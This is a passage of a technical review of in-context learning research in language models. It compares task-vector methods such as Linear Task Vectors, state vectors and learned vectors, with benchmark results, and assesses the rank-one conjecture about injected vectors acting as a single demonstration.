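$$d_{\mathrm{NTP}} \le C_1 C_2 \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{zs}} - v \rVert^2}$$

Here $C_1$ limits how much the model's output matrix can stretch a vector, and $C_2$ does the same for the logarithm of the softmax. The proof shows that if two states are close, their label scores are close, and so are their log-probabilities. The divergence is therefore small, because it is an average of differences between log-probabilities. But two states can be far apart and still produce the same predictions, so some of the fitting effort goes into differences that don't affect the answer.

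The procedure is short:

1. Take $N = 256$ unlabelled queries from the training set.
2. Run the model on each query twice, with and without the 30 demonstrations, and save the last token's final state each time.
3. Collect the zero-shot states as the columns of a matrix $H$, and the differences $h_{\mathrm{icl}} - h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ as the columns of $Y$.
4. Find the matrix $B$ that best predicts $Y$ from $H$, with a penalty on large entries.
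5. For a new query, compute the zero-shot state, add $v = B\,h_{\mathrm{zs}}$ and read off the answer.

Step 4 is *ridge regression*, which has an exact solution:

$$B^\star = \arg\min_B \lVert Y - BH\rVert_F^2 + \lambda \lVert B\rVert_F^2 = YH^\top\big(HH^\top + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

The subscript $F$ means summing the squares of all the entries. The penalty, with $\lambda = 5$, is needed because $B$ has about 16.8 million entries in Llama-3.1-8B, while 256 queries provide only about a million numbers to fit. Without the penalty, infinitely many matrices would fit the data equally well.

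A standard identity makes the result easier to interpret:

$$v = B^\star h = Y\big(H^\top H + \lambda I\big)^{-1}H^\top h$$

In this form, $v$ is a weighted sum of the 256 recorded differences, and the weights depend on how the new query's state compares with the recorded ones. Roughly speaking, the method estimates the demonstrations' effect on a new query from their effect on similar queries. It is called the Linear Task Vector, although it requires storing a matrix.

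### What a query-dependent vector can do

At the final layer, a fixed vector can only move the threshold between two classes. With the matrix, and leaving normalisation aside, the margin between classes $a$ and $b$ becomes

$$(w_a - w_b)\cdot(h + Bh) = \big[(I + B)^\top(w_a - w_b)\big]\cdot h$$

where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two labels. The matrix changes the direction along which the model compares queries, so it can put them in a new order.

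In a simple example, the final state has two entries, and the model answers "subjective" when the first is positive. But the first entry reflects the sentence's topic, and only the second reflects whether the sentence expresses an opinion. Adding a constant to the first entry won't help. A matrix that subtracts the first entry and puts the second in its place solves the task.

In effect, Kwon and colleagues train a linear classifier on zero-shot states, with the model's in-context states as the teacher. The classifier can recover only distinctions that the zero-shot states already encode linearly.

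They also tested a constant vector, the mean of the 256 differences, at the same layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Its average accuracy over eight benchmarks was 55.7%, below both zero-shot (63.5%) and the linear map (75.2%). One possible reason is that demonstrations spread the margins out as well as shifting them. A slight bias towards one label is harmless when the margins are widely spread, but it can push nearly every query into one class when they are tightly bunched, as they are in zero-shot.

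More flexible maps did better. A small two-layer network reached 77.7%, and a 16-layer one reached 79.4%, though extracting it took about 5.5 times as much compute as the linear map. So the effect of the demonstrations isn't entirely linear in the zero-shot state.

### Results on eight benchmarks

The main experiments cover five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. The eight benchmarks are three on the sentiment of reviews (SST-2, SST-5 and MR), two on topics (AGNews and DBPedia), and one each on question types (TREC), hate speech (HateSpeech18) and subjectivity (Subj). Each method gets 30 demonstrations, or slightly fewer where the labels don't divide evenly. These are the accuracies for LLaMA-2-13B, averaged over five draws of demonstrations:

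| Method | SST-5 | Subj | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 20.80% | 49.80% | 59.15% |
| Function vector | 21.40% | 50.00% | 60.02% |
| Implicit in-context learning, default strengths | 25.96% | 50.00% | 60.37% |
| Hendel-style task vector | 33.64% | 49.72% | 69.40% |
| State vector | 36.08% | 49.40% | 70.22% |
| Linear Task Vector | 41.88% | 78.76% | 79.46% |
| With demonstrations | 46.52% | 82.28% | 82.97% |

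Kwon and colleagues compare only the probabilities of the task's labels, so the model always answers with a label, even zero-shot. This makes the test hard for fixed vectors, because a vector can't improve the score just by making the model answer with a label.

SST-5 has five labels, ranging from "terrible" to "great". The Hendel-style vector and the state vector recover between half and three fifths of the improvement from the demonstrations, and the function vector recovers almost none. On Subj, where the model classifies sentences as objective or subjective, every fixed vector stays at chance. The Linear Task Vector performs nearly as well as the demonstrations, so the zero-shot state must already have contained most of the relevant information, which the model's output step wasn't using.

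These two results depend on the model. The Hendel-style vector raises Qwen-3-8B from 66.4% to 76.0% on Subj. On SST-5 in Llama-3.1-8B, the Linear Task Vector beats the state vector by only 1.6 points, and both score about ten points or more below prompting with the demonstrations.

The comparison is also unfair to implicit in-context learning. That method averages block outputs from the demonstrations and mixes them into the query's own block outputs. Li, Xu and colleagues run the model on each demonstration separately, so the order of the demonstrations cannot affect the result. Four numbers per layer set the proportions of the mix, or 128 numbers in a 32-layer model. The original method fits these numbers to the correct labels of the demonstrations, adding random noise to the hidden states to make the fit less fragile. Fitting takes a minute or two on one GPU, and the fitted numbers also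 work for new demonstrations of the same task.

Kwon and colleagues left these numbers at their starting values in the main comparison, to keep it free of training. In a separate test they fitted them:

| Model | Best fixed vector | Implicit in-context learning, fitted | Linear Task Vector | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8% | 68.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 76.0% | 72.1% | 79.6% | 85.8% |
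| LLaMA-2-7B | 68.3% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 70.2% | 80.5% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.8% | 71.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |

In LLaMA-2-13B, fitting raises implicit in-context learning from 60.4% to 80.5%, so nearly all of the method's benefit comes from the fitted proportions. With fitting, it beats the Linear Task Vector in both LLaMA-2 models but loses in the other three models. Kwon and colleagues highlight a 9.2-point lead over the best fixed vector, but this is the largest of five such leads, and the smallest is 2.9 points.

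Results on LLaMA-2-7B also show the limits of imitation. On Subj, the model reaches only 54.5% with demonstrations, and the Linear Task Vector, which copies their effect, reaches 50.3%. Implicit in-context learning reaches 81.6% because it fits its proportions to correct labels, so it doesn't copy the mistakes the model makes with demonstrations. A lower $d_{\mathrm{NTP}}$ would not help here. But fitting to a few labels is also unreliable, and the same method performs at chance on Subj in Qwen-2.5-7B and on HateSpeech18 in Llama-3.1-8B.

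The Linear Task Vector also uses more data than the other methods, although the extra queries are unlabeled. When Kwon and colleagues gave every method the same 256 queries in Llama-3.1-8B, with labels for all methods except their own, the best fixed vector's score rose to 72.6% and the Linear Task Vector's lead shrank from 4.7 points to 2.9.

### Cost and longer answers

In Llama-3.1-8B, a query takes 0.0226 seconds with the Linear Task Vector, compared with 0.0220 zero-shot and 0.2238 with demonstrations. Extracting the vector takes 43 seconds, compared with 28 for a Hendel-style vector and 199 for a function vector. After about 210 queries, the time saved by not processing demonstrations exceeds the extraction time. LoRA, a common method that trains small additions to the weights, was more accurate than the Linear Task Vector when trained for the same goal with 30 or 50 demonstrations,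 but took about three times as long. It was less accurate with ten demonstrations.

Kwon and colleagues also report that their method has the lowest error of any task vector on predicting the outputs of random mathematical functions, but this is weak evidence for the method. On their linear functions, its squared error is 5.13, and always answering zero would give an expected error of 6. On the nonlinear ones, its error is 3.45, which is worse than the 3 expected from always answering zero and the 3.33 from prompting with the demonstrations themselves.

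Longer answers remain difficult. Applying the correction only to the first token raised the BLEU score for English-to-French translation, which measures overlap with a reference translation, from 28.4 to 30.5, compared with 35.7 for demonstrations. On grade-school mathematics problems, the same version scored 20.4%, slightly below zero-shot. Fitting and applying the correction at every token raised this to 28.6%, still far below the 49.7% with worked examples in the prompt.

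Li and Wang (2026), in *DeCoVec*, handle longer answers by computing the difference afresh for every token instead of predicting it. They work with the scores $z$ that the model assigns to each word in its vocabulary:

$$\tilde z = z_{\mathrm{base}} + \lambda\,(z_{\mathrm{icl}} - z_{\mathrm{zs}})$$

The base prompt also contains demonstrations, so the method amplifies their effect rather than replacing them. If both prompts held the same demonstrations, the result would be $(1+\lambda)\,z_{\mathrm{icl}} - \lambda\, z_{\mathrm{zs}}$, which moves the in-context prediction further from the zero-shot one. Li and Wang tested seven models with up to 9 billion parameters. The largest gain over ordinary demonstrations was 5.5 points, averaged over two mathematics benchmarks, and a few combinations got slightly worse. The model has to process three prompts for each token, so the method doesn't save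 the compute that demonstrations require.

### Borrowing the demonstrations' effect from a larger model

The regression can use a different model as the teacher. Kwon and colleagues ran the demonstrations through Qwen-2.5-72B and applied the result to Qwen-2.5-7B. The two models' hidden states differ in length, so they cannot be subtracted from each other. The regression instead uses output scores, which line up because the models share a vocabulary. It predicts $z_{\mathrm{icl}}^{\mathrm{72B}} - z_{\mathrm{zs}}^{\mathrm{7B}}$ from the small model's zero-shot hidden state. This test used ten demonstrations, or 14 for DBPedia, which has 14 classes.

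| Benchmark | 7B, own vector | 7B, vector from 72B | 7B, demonstrations | 72B, demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subj | 66.5% | 90.2% | 76.0% | 95.8% |
| DBPedia | 77.2% | 92.7% | 83.5% | 95.6% |
| SST-5 | 33.2% | 42.5% | 46.6% | 46.1% |
| TREC | 84.3% | 71.2% | 87.0% | 75.4% |
| Average of eight | 73.6% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 84.3% |

The small model gains 6.4 points on average and matches what the large one achieves with its own Linear Task Vector. On Subj and DBPedia, it does better with the transferred vector than with demonstrations in its prompt. But on TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, the large model does worse than the small one with these demonstrations, and the transferred vector lowers the small model's accuracy by 13 points. The transfer carries over the large model's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so it is worth checking first that the large model is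 better at the task.

### Averaging and weighting the model's own outputs

Some methods stay closer to extraction by recombining activations that the model produced from demonstrations. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, save the attention outputs at the separator in each of the first $L$ layers. During the zero-shot run, they replace the separator's own attention outputs with these saved outputs.

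A single *state vector* of this kind is mathematically equivalent to a Hendel-style task vector. The separator's hidden state after layer $L$ depends only on its starting vector and the attention outputs it has received, because the feed-forward outputs are computed from these. Replacing all the attention outputs therefore reproduces the whole hidden state. The two forms differ after averaging, because the feed-forward networks then process the averaged attention outputs.

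A prompt with ten demonstrations has a separator after every input, so each input can serve as a pseudo sample for the demonstrations before it. Li, Liu and colleagues average the state vectors from the last seven separators, because the earlier ones follow too few examples. They then treat the change in the state vector from one separator to the next, $E_i = V_i - V_{i-1}$, as a step of gradient descent, and add a running combination of these steps to the average. This second stage is based on *momentum*, a technique that smooths the steps in ordinary training.

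On six word-level tasks in Llama 2 7B, zero-shot accuracy was 53.7% with the Hendel-style vector, 63.9% after averaging and 65.2% with momentum, compared with 72.5% for demonstrations. Averaging accounted for most of the gain and also made the results much more stable. For example, when the task was to name a landmark's country, the standard deviation over five runs fell from 26.3 points to 1.7.

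The analogy with gradient descent seems loose. Accuracy fell to 6.7% when momentum was replaced with Adam, a standard algorithm for training language models, and to 0.8% with RMSprop, a related algorithm. The search over these algorithms' settings was not exhaustive, but one would expect higher accuracy if the differences between separators really behaved like gradients.

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, start from function vectors, which give every selected head the same weight and ignore the rest. They use all the heads and learn a weight for each. The vector for layer $\ell$ is

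$$v_\ell = \sum_j \omega_{\ell j}\,\bar a_{\ell j}$$

where $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the head's average output on demonstrations and $\omega_{\ell j}$ is its learned weight. Each layer receives its own vector. GPT-J needs only 448 weights, but the training is heavy, with 10,000 examples per task and about 120,000 steps. The demonstrations used in training have shuffled labels, so the weights have to supply the task.

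This *Learnable Task Vector* scored highest in 29 of 30 comparisons, which covered 15 tasks, each with and without demonstrations in the prompt. Without demonstrations, it averaged about 41% over the published figures, against 31% for in-context vectors and 24–26% for function vectors, state vectors and Hendel-style vectors. The exception was picking out a place name in a sentence, where function vectors scored 38% and the Learnable Task Vector scored 27%. The weights showed no visible pattern, so they are of little use for identifying which heads matter.

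The last three averages are also a reason for caution about baselines, because a method's lead in one paper may depend a good deal on how carefully the researchers tuned the competing methods. Li, Liu and colleagues found that averaged state vectors beat Hendel-style vectors by six points in GPT-J, but Saglam and colleagues found no such advantage in the same model on a different set of tasks.

Saglam and colleagues also tested small transformers trained to infer mathematical functions from examples. These models fail when a prompt is longer than any in their training data, but they kept working with 96 learned head weights. The weights were trained only for correct outputs, yet they also brought the distribution of final hidden states close to that of the same model on prompts of a familiar length. For linear functions, the divergence between the two distributions fell from 1.10 to 0.30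 at best. Kwon and colleagues, by contrast, aimed directly for close final states.

### Training directly on the answers

Yang, Cho and colleagues use no demonstrations. They add a vector $\theta$ to a hidden state in the zero-shot run and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise $-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$, where $y$ is the correct answer. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Llama-3.1-8B only the 4,096 numbers in $\theta$ are trained.

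On the same seven tasks used to test extracted vectors, a *Learned Task Vector* at the last token of layer 16 averaged 83.5% accuracy. This is more than twice the score of either extracted vector there and a few points higher than with eight demonstrations. Trained vectors also work where extracted ones fail. One at the fourth token of the prompt scored 78.4%, and trained vectors still give useful accuracy in the upper layers. Those layers can therefore use a suitable vector, but the extracted ones are unsuitable there.

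The vectors work differently at different depths. Projecting a vector trained for an upper layer onto the vocabulary yields words related to the task, while a vector trained for a lower layer yields apparently random words. The upper-layer vector also pushes the hidden state directly towards the labels. Yang, Cho and colleagues used their fitted matrix to describe what the later layers do to an injected vector, and split it into a rotation and a stretch. Applying only the rotation to a lower-layer vector turned it towards the labels, and projecting it then yielded words related to the task.

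Much of the effect of $\theta$ passes through attention heads. Each head multiplies a hidden state by a fixed matrix before passing it on. When the experimenters applied these matrices to $\theta$, summed the results over all the later heads and injected the sum instead of $\theta$, they recovered much of the gain. Switching off the 10% of heads that responded most to $\theta$ reduced accuracy far more than switching off a random 10%.

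Ding and colleagues train two vectors and add them to the input embeddings. They add a *readout vector* to the last token of the prompt and the words that introduce the answer, and a *context vector* to nearly all the other tokens. They train the vectors using correct answers on prompts with and without demonstrations. After training, the vectors can be used without demonstrations.

Using one vector for all the tokens is a poor compromise for two reasons. First, if the vector's total size is fixed, it is spread over every token, including those where it doesn't help. When only two tokens out of 50 matter, the shared vector achieves $\sqrt{2/50}$, or a fifth, of the initial improvement that a vector for those two alone would give. Second, the two groups of tokens need changes in different directions. On the 18 tasks from Hendel and colleagues, the directions that would most reduce the error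 for each group were close to perpendicular in all five models tested. Two vectors outperformed one by an average of 43.7 points in the third of cases where the directions differed most, and by 27.5 points where they differed least.

The two vectors averaged 91.5% over the same 18 tasks and five models, compared with 90.8% for fifteen demonstrations, 75.8% for Hendel-style vectors and 48.2% for function vectors. Park and colleagues' method of editing individual heads reached 91.0%, so the two vectors' lead over it is too small to mean much.

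Ding and colleagues also tried each vector alone on questions about images. Without any vector, the right answer often ranked first among the task's possible answers, but the model almost never produced it. The context vector made the right answer rank first more often but rarely changed the output. The readout vector got the model to answer. Ding and colleagues conclude that the two vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has.

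### Whether a trained vector still describes the model

If an extracted vector enables a model to do the task zero-shot, the activations it came from must have contained the necessary information. This inference is weaker when the vector is fitted, especially if the fit has a lot of freedom.

| Method | Example model | Numbers fitted per task | Target of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit in-context learning | Llama 2 7B | 128 | Correct labels |
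| Learnable Task Vector | GPT-J | 448 | Correct answers |
| Learned Task Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | Correct answers |
| Two embedding vectors | LLaMA 7B | 8,192 | Correct answers |
| Linear Task Vector | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.8 million | In-context final states |

The methods in the first two rows can only combine activations that the model produced from demonstrations, so their success is still evidence about what those activations contain. A Learned Task Vector can point in any direction, including directions that no prompt would produce, so it can succeed without matching anything in those activations. For example, it succeeds at the fourth token, where the extracted vectors are nearly useless, so it is unlikely to be a cleaner copy of something the model stores there.

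The Linear Task Vector is fitted to the model's in-context behaviour, but it acts after the last block, so it cannot show how the model's layers form or use a representation of the task. In the transfer experiment, the 7B model sorts sentences by subjectivity better with a correction fitted to the 72B model's outputs than with its own demonstrations. Although this correction works, it cannot be a record of how the 7B model represents the task in context, because it was fitted to another model's outputs.

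Some evidence suggests that trained vectors have effects similar to those of demonstrations. On a sentiment task, Yang, Cho and colleagues found that a trained vector moves the later hidden states towards the path they follow with demonstrations. Vectors from five separate training runs on the same task also point in similar directions, while those for different tasks mostly don't. The main exception is a pair of tasks that both use the labels "true" and "false". The label words may largely determine the direction, but both tasks also involve judging whether one sentence follows from another, so the similarity could come from the task itself.

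A stronger test would remove the trained direction from the model's hidden states during an ordinary run with demonstrations. If accuracy on the task fell much further than after removing a random direction, that would be evidence that the model uses the trained direction when it learns from examples.

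## Whether the vector acts as a single demonstration

Hendel and colleagues describe the task vector as holding the parameters of the function that the demonstrations follow. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected vector instead works like a single demonstration, which the model makes by taking a weighted sum of the original ones. This would limit what a vector can do, because a single demonstration can fit many different functions, whereas parameters could specify any function the model knows.

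Dong and colleagues have since weakened their wording. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version calls the vector a representative demonstration "distilled from the original ones" and no longer calls it a linear combination.

### The argument for linear attention

The argument starts with a simplified transformer that uses *linear attention*, which omits the softmax that normally turns attention scores into weights. Each prompt has a hidden matrix $W$, and its demonstrations are pairs of length-$d$ vectors $(x_i, y_i)$ with $y_i = Wx_i$. The model's task is regression, predicting $Wx$ for a new $x$.

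Earlier theoretical work showed that the best single layer of linear attention estimates $W$ by

$$W' \propto \sum_i y_i x_i^\top = YX^\top$$

where the columns of $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and outputs. This is one step of gradient descent. At $W = 0$, the gradient of the squared error $\tfrac12\sum_i \lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2$ is $-\sum_i y_i x_i^\top$, so a step downhill moves the estimate towards $YX^\top$.

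Each demonstration adds one term $y_i x_i^\top$, a matrix of *rank* one. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which its outputs can point, and this matrix turns every input into a multiple of $y_i$. With $k$ demonstrations, the sum has rank at most $k$, and never more than $d$. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) proves this bound and tests it on a transformer trained on linear functions with $d = 16$. The predictions improved with each added demonstration up to about 16, after which more demonstrations didn't help.

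Dong and colleagues add the separator tokens, writing each demonstration as three tokens, $x_i$, an arrow and $y_i$, where the arrow is a vector of zeros. They prove that the training loss has critical points, where its gradient is zero, at which the first layer mainly merges each input with its output and writes a weighted sum of the demonstrations into each arrow. If the weights are $b$, each arrow then holds the pair $(Xb, Yb)$, up to scale. Because $W$ is linear, $W(Xb) = Yb$, so this pair is itself a correct demonstration of the task.

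If an experimenter copies this arrow into a prompt that contains only a query, the later layers have one demonstration to work with. Their estimate is

$$W' = (Yb)(Xb)^\top$$

which has rank one no matter how many demonstrations went into the sum. Adding layers doesn't help, because in this model every prediction remains a multiple of $Yb$.

A tiny example shows what gets lost. Let the letter a be $(1,0)$ and A be $(0,1)$, and let the task be to swap them. The two demonstrations a → A and A → a, kept separate, give

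$$YX^\top = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

which swaps the letters correctly. Summed with weights of 1 and ½, they become a single pair with input $(1, ½)$ and output $(½, 1)$. The resulting estimate sends a to $(½, 1)$ and A to $(¼, ½)$. Both answers favour A, so the model is right about a and wrong about A. With equal weights, both answers would be a tie.

### The rank-one limit

Dong and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Suppose that $W$ has rank one and maps two non-zero vectors to each other, so $y = Wx$ and $x = Wy$. Any rank-one matrix has the form $W = uv^\top$, so

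$$y = (v\cdot x)\,u \quad\text{and}\quad x = (v\cdot y)\,u$$

Both vectors are multiples of $u$, and therefore $y = \lambda x$ for some number $\lambda$. It follows that

$$x = Wy = \lambda Wx = \lambda y = \lambda^2 x$$

so $\lambda$ is 1 or −1, and either $x = y$ or $x = -y$. Both cases are possible. The matrix $xx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ returns $x$ unchanged, and its negative returns $-x$.

To test this limit on language models, they built *bijection tasks*, which combine a one-to-one mapping with its inverse. For example, the correct answer to the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →" is "d". Each query has only one correct answer, but whether the model should apply the mapping or its inverse depends on the query.

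### Two-way tasks in Llama-7B

Dong and colleagues compared giving Llama-7B ten demonstrations with injecting a vector into it. The forward columns show accuracy when all the pairs go from left to right.

| Task | Forward, demonstrations | Forward, vector | Two-way, demonstrations | Two-way, vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a ↔ A | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| go ↔ going | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
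| dog ↔ dogs | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English ↔ Italian | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| English ↔ Spanish | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| go ↔ gone | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| English ↔ French | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| go ↔ went | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Copying a letter | – | – | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Antonyms | – | – | 0.83 | 0.73 |

The vector fails most clearly at swapping case, where it scores 0.55 and the demonstrations score 1.00. Its mistakes tend to be the right letter in the wrong case. The two exceptions at the bottom, copying and antonyms, are the ones the proof allows, if copying is treated as $x = y$ and antonyms as $x = -y$.

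The rows for case, gerunds and plurals are better evidence than those for French, go ↔ went and go ↔ gone, because a vector can hardly pass on a rule that the model did not pick up from the demonstrations. On go ↔ went, the model is nearly perfect in each direction separately but scores only 0.52 with the demonstrations themselves, about what it would score by always converting in the same direction. The results for French and go ↔ gone are similar.

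Over the eight tasks above copying, the vector's average accuracy is 0.85 when the directions are separate and 0.42, almost exactly half, when they are mixed. Average accuracy with the demonstrations falls less, from 0.92 to 0.69. If half the queries come from each side, a vector that always applied one direction, or guessed, would also lose half its accuracy. So the vector seems to convey which two forms are involved, but not how to choose between them.

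### Whether rank is the reason

The rank-one limit explains the failure on two-way tasks less well than it first appears to, because taken literally it also rules out ordinary one-way tasks, which vectors do well on. A rank-one matrix sends every input to a multiple of the same vector, so it cannot turn "go" into "going" and "eat" into "eating" unless the two outputs point in the same or opposite directions. In Hendel and colleagues' experiments, LLaMA 13B always gave the next letter of the alphabet correctly with an injected vector, but a matrix that moves every letter one place along needs about as many independent output directions as there are letters.

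Copying has the same problem. In the proof, a rank-one matrix can return one vector unchanged, but returning 26 linearly independent letter vectors unchanged takes a matrix of rank 26. The explanation for antonyms also requires the two vectors in every pair, such as "happy" and "sad", to be negatives of each other.

One could reply that a real model already knows its verb forms, so a demonstration only has to indicate which known function to apply. This is plausible, and it preserves an informal version of the conjecture, because "a → A" alone doesn't show what to do with B. But a model that uses demonstrations this way isn't limited to rank one, so the theorem no longer explains the failure.

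The pseudo sample might explain it instead. Suppose the extraction prompt mixes both directions and ends with "D →". By the layer where the experimenter reads the vector, the hidden state may already encode that this answer should be in lower case. The vector would then contain "lower case" instead of "swap case" and would work only for queries in upper case. Dong and colleagues derive weights that leave the final query out of the sum, so on their account the choice of pseudo sample should make no difference. Sorting the test queries by whether they come from the same side as the pseudo sample would help decide between these explanations.

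Jhingran (2026), in *Rules Amortize, Pairings Don't*, tested GPT-2 on tasks from the same collection, one direction at a time. Extracted vectors scored at most 0.10, even on tasks where ten demonstrations scored above 0.80. Jhingran attributes the vectors' low scores to the rank limit. But extracted vectors handle the same one-way tasks in Llama-7B, so the model is a more likely cause. A trained fixed vector also scored 0.57 on turning present-tense verbs into gerunds in GPT-2-large, and 0.82 in the opposite direction. No fixed vector could score this well if it worked as a single linear demonstration.

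Jhingran also trained a small network that computes a new update for each query from the query's hidden state and a summary of the demonstrations. It scored 0.83 and 0.89 on the two gerund tasks and beat the fixed vector on seven of nine tasks, so letting the update depend on the query does help. On antonyms, however, the network scored 0.30, below both the fixed vector (0.42) and demonstrations (0.70). According to the conjecture, antonyms are one of the two cases that a fixed vector should handle. None of these experiments combined both directions in one task, so they don't test the two-way failure directly.

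### From the linear model to a language model

The theoretical model is much simpler than Llama. It has no feed-forward networks, its inputs follow a normal distribution, and Dong and colleagues restrict its parameters so that it handles inputs, outputs and positions separately. They prove that suitable critical points exist, but this doesn't guarantee that training will reach them. In the small models they trained, though, the learned weights had the predicted pattern, and injecting a vector worked about as well as giving the model one real demonstration.

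It is less clear why a model would form such vectors. Linear models trained with arrows in the prompt reached about the same error as those trained without them, so the sums stored in the arrows brought no benefit. Dong and colleagues show that the sums become useful when training includes dropout, which randomly deletes tokens, because an arrow can then serve as a backup for a lost demonstration. Developers don't always use dropout to train language models, but the paper suggests, without showing it, that position encodings and normalisation disturb the tokens in a similar way.

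For evidence from a real language model, they turned to *saliency maps*. For each layer $\ell$, they computed

$$S_\ell = \sum_h \left| A_{\ell,h} \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{\ell,h}} \right|$$

where $A_{\ell,h}$ contains the attention weights of head $h$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the correct answer. A connection between two tokens scores highly if it has a large attention weight and if changing that weight would affect the loss. At layer 10, each output token drew mainly on its own input–output pair. At layer 12, the final arrow drew on the outputs of all the demonstrations. The best layer for injection was 13.

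This order matches the theory, in which the model first merges each pair and then sums the pairs. But almost any account of task vectors would predict that the final arrow gathers information from the demonstrations shortly before the best injection layer. The maps show where information moves, but not whether the arrow stores it as an input and an output, which is the distinctive part of the conjecture.

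Dong and colleagues also changed one demonstration at a time and measured how much the extracted vector moved. Later demonstrations had more influence than earlier ones. The theory predicts this trend once it includes dropout and assumes that tokens cannot attend to later tokens.

Yang, Cho and colleagues' finding that an injected vector's effect travels almost linearly through the later layers does not seem to justify the step from linear attention, because the formula $(Yb)(Xb)^\top$ contains the vector twice. Reversing the sign of the whole vector would leave the estimate unchanged, since the two minus signs cancel, but it would reverse a linear effect. Injecting $-v$ would therefore be an easy test of the conjecture in its literal form.

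### Comparison with real demonstrations

If the vector acts as one demonstration, its accuracy should be close to that of a prompt with one real demonstration. Dong and colleagues published both accuracies for Llama-13B, as percentages. The vectors come from prompts with ten demonstrations.

| Type of task | Vector alone | One demonstration | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 68.8 | 69.5 | 78.8 | 86.2 |
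| Algorithmic | 86.2 | 73.7 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| Translation | 73.5 | 57.8 | 75.7 | 80.0 |
| Linguistic | 85.2 | 56.2 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| Two-way | 50.7 | 44.8 | 56.5 | 62.2 |

Only the results for factual tasks fit the simple prediction that the vector performs like a single demonstration. On linguistic tasks, such as forming gerunds and plurals, the vector beats one demonstration by 29 points and three demonstrations by a small margin.

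The linear theory does not explain such a lead. If the inputs follow a standard normal distribution and the squared weights sum to one, the summed input $Xb$ has the same distribution as a single input, so the summed pair is no more informative than a random real demonstration.

The later description of the vector as a "representative" demonstration fits the table better. A single word pair is often a poor guide to the task because several rules may fit it, whereas a combination of ten pairs could keep what they share and lose what is specific to each. But a vector as informative as three real demonstrations is a demonstration only in a loose sense, and it is then hard to say what result would count against the conjecture. The two-way row supports the conjecture most, since the vector's result there falls between those for one and two demonstrations.

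### A vector at every separator

If one vector supplies one demonstration, several vectors should supply several. A prompt with $N$ demonstrations and a query has $N+1$ arrows. Dong and colleagues extracted $N+1$ vectors from different prompts and overwrote every arrow, where the standard method overwrites only the last one. These are the percentages for two-way tasks in Llama-13B:

| Real demonstrations in the prompt | No injection | Last arrow only | Every arrow |
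|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

The extra vectors add between 1.3 and 2.1 points, which is close to the variation between repeated trials. Across the five types of task, overwriting every arrow did better in 14 of 20 comparisons. The six losses were all on translation and linguistic tasks, each by less than 0.6 points.

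The gains are in the direction the conjecture predicts, but they are weak evidence about the rank limit, because these prompts already contain real demonstrations and so give the model more than one pair even with a single vector. A stricter test would be to put several vectors in a prompt with no real demonstrations and check whether accuracy on two-way tasks recovers. The method also loses the main practical benefit of a task vector, because the demonstrations have to stay in the prompt. Tikhonov and colleagues also argue for using several vectors, but their reason is that complex tasks have several parts.

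### Transformers trained from scratch

Yang and colleagues found no task vectors at the arrows in small GPT-2-style models they trained from scratch, although in the linear theory the arrows collect the demonstrations. When an arrow stood between each input and output, its hidden states were nearly the same for different tasks, and injecting them did no better than chance with any of the four extraction methods they tried. Task vectors appeared only when the prompt began with a placeholder and then alternated inputs and outputs with no arrow between them, and they were at the output tokens.

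This counts against the conjecture but doesn't refute it. The models of Yang and colleagues had softmax attention and feed-forward networks. The main ones also lacked position encodings, which the linear model needs to pair each input with its output. The theory also implies that arrows help only if something disturbs the tokens during training. Still, being placed between the input and the output is evidently not enough for a separator to encode the task.

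Where vectors did form, they look at least as much like stored parameters as like a stored demonstration. In the regression task, the hidden weights $w$ are a list of six numbers. Input tokens attended mostly to the previous output token, and output tokens attended to themselves and the previous output token. The model could be using this pattern to keep a running estimate of $w$. A single demonstration reveals $w$ along only one of six directions, that of its own input, yet injection did far better than random guessing. Prior knowledge may explain part of this, since the training weights were clustered around six fixed centres. But a hidden state with 64 entries is also large enough to hold $w$ itself.

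Yang and colleagues found that vectors were most distinct in fairly shallow models, and just before the in-context error stopped falling. In a four-layer model with five-number inputs, the vector was clearest around the fourth demonstration and then faded. In deeper models, the task information spread over several layers. Yang and colleagues suspect that deeper models can approximate the least-squares solution in a single pass, so they don't need to store an intermediate summary.

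Other changes to the model support this explanation. Quadrupling the size of the hidden states weakened the vectors for regression but strengthened them for a modular arithmetic task, which perhaps has no such shortcut. Restricting attention to the last few tokens made the vectors more stable but slightly worsened in-context learning. A compact task vector therefore seems to be one of several ways to learn from examples, and a model may be more likely to use it when it can't easily work from all the examples at once.

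The extra training loss, which penalized wrong answers after injection, also made the vectors less noisy. In an ordinary three-layer model, a vector from one prompt did no better than guessing, and an average over 50 prompts performed slightly worse than in-context learning. With the extra loss, averaging over five prompts was enough to match in-context learning.

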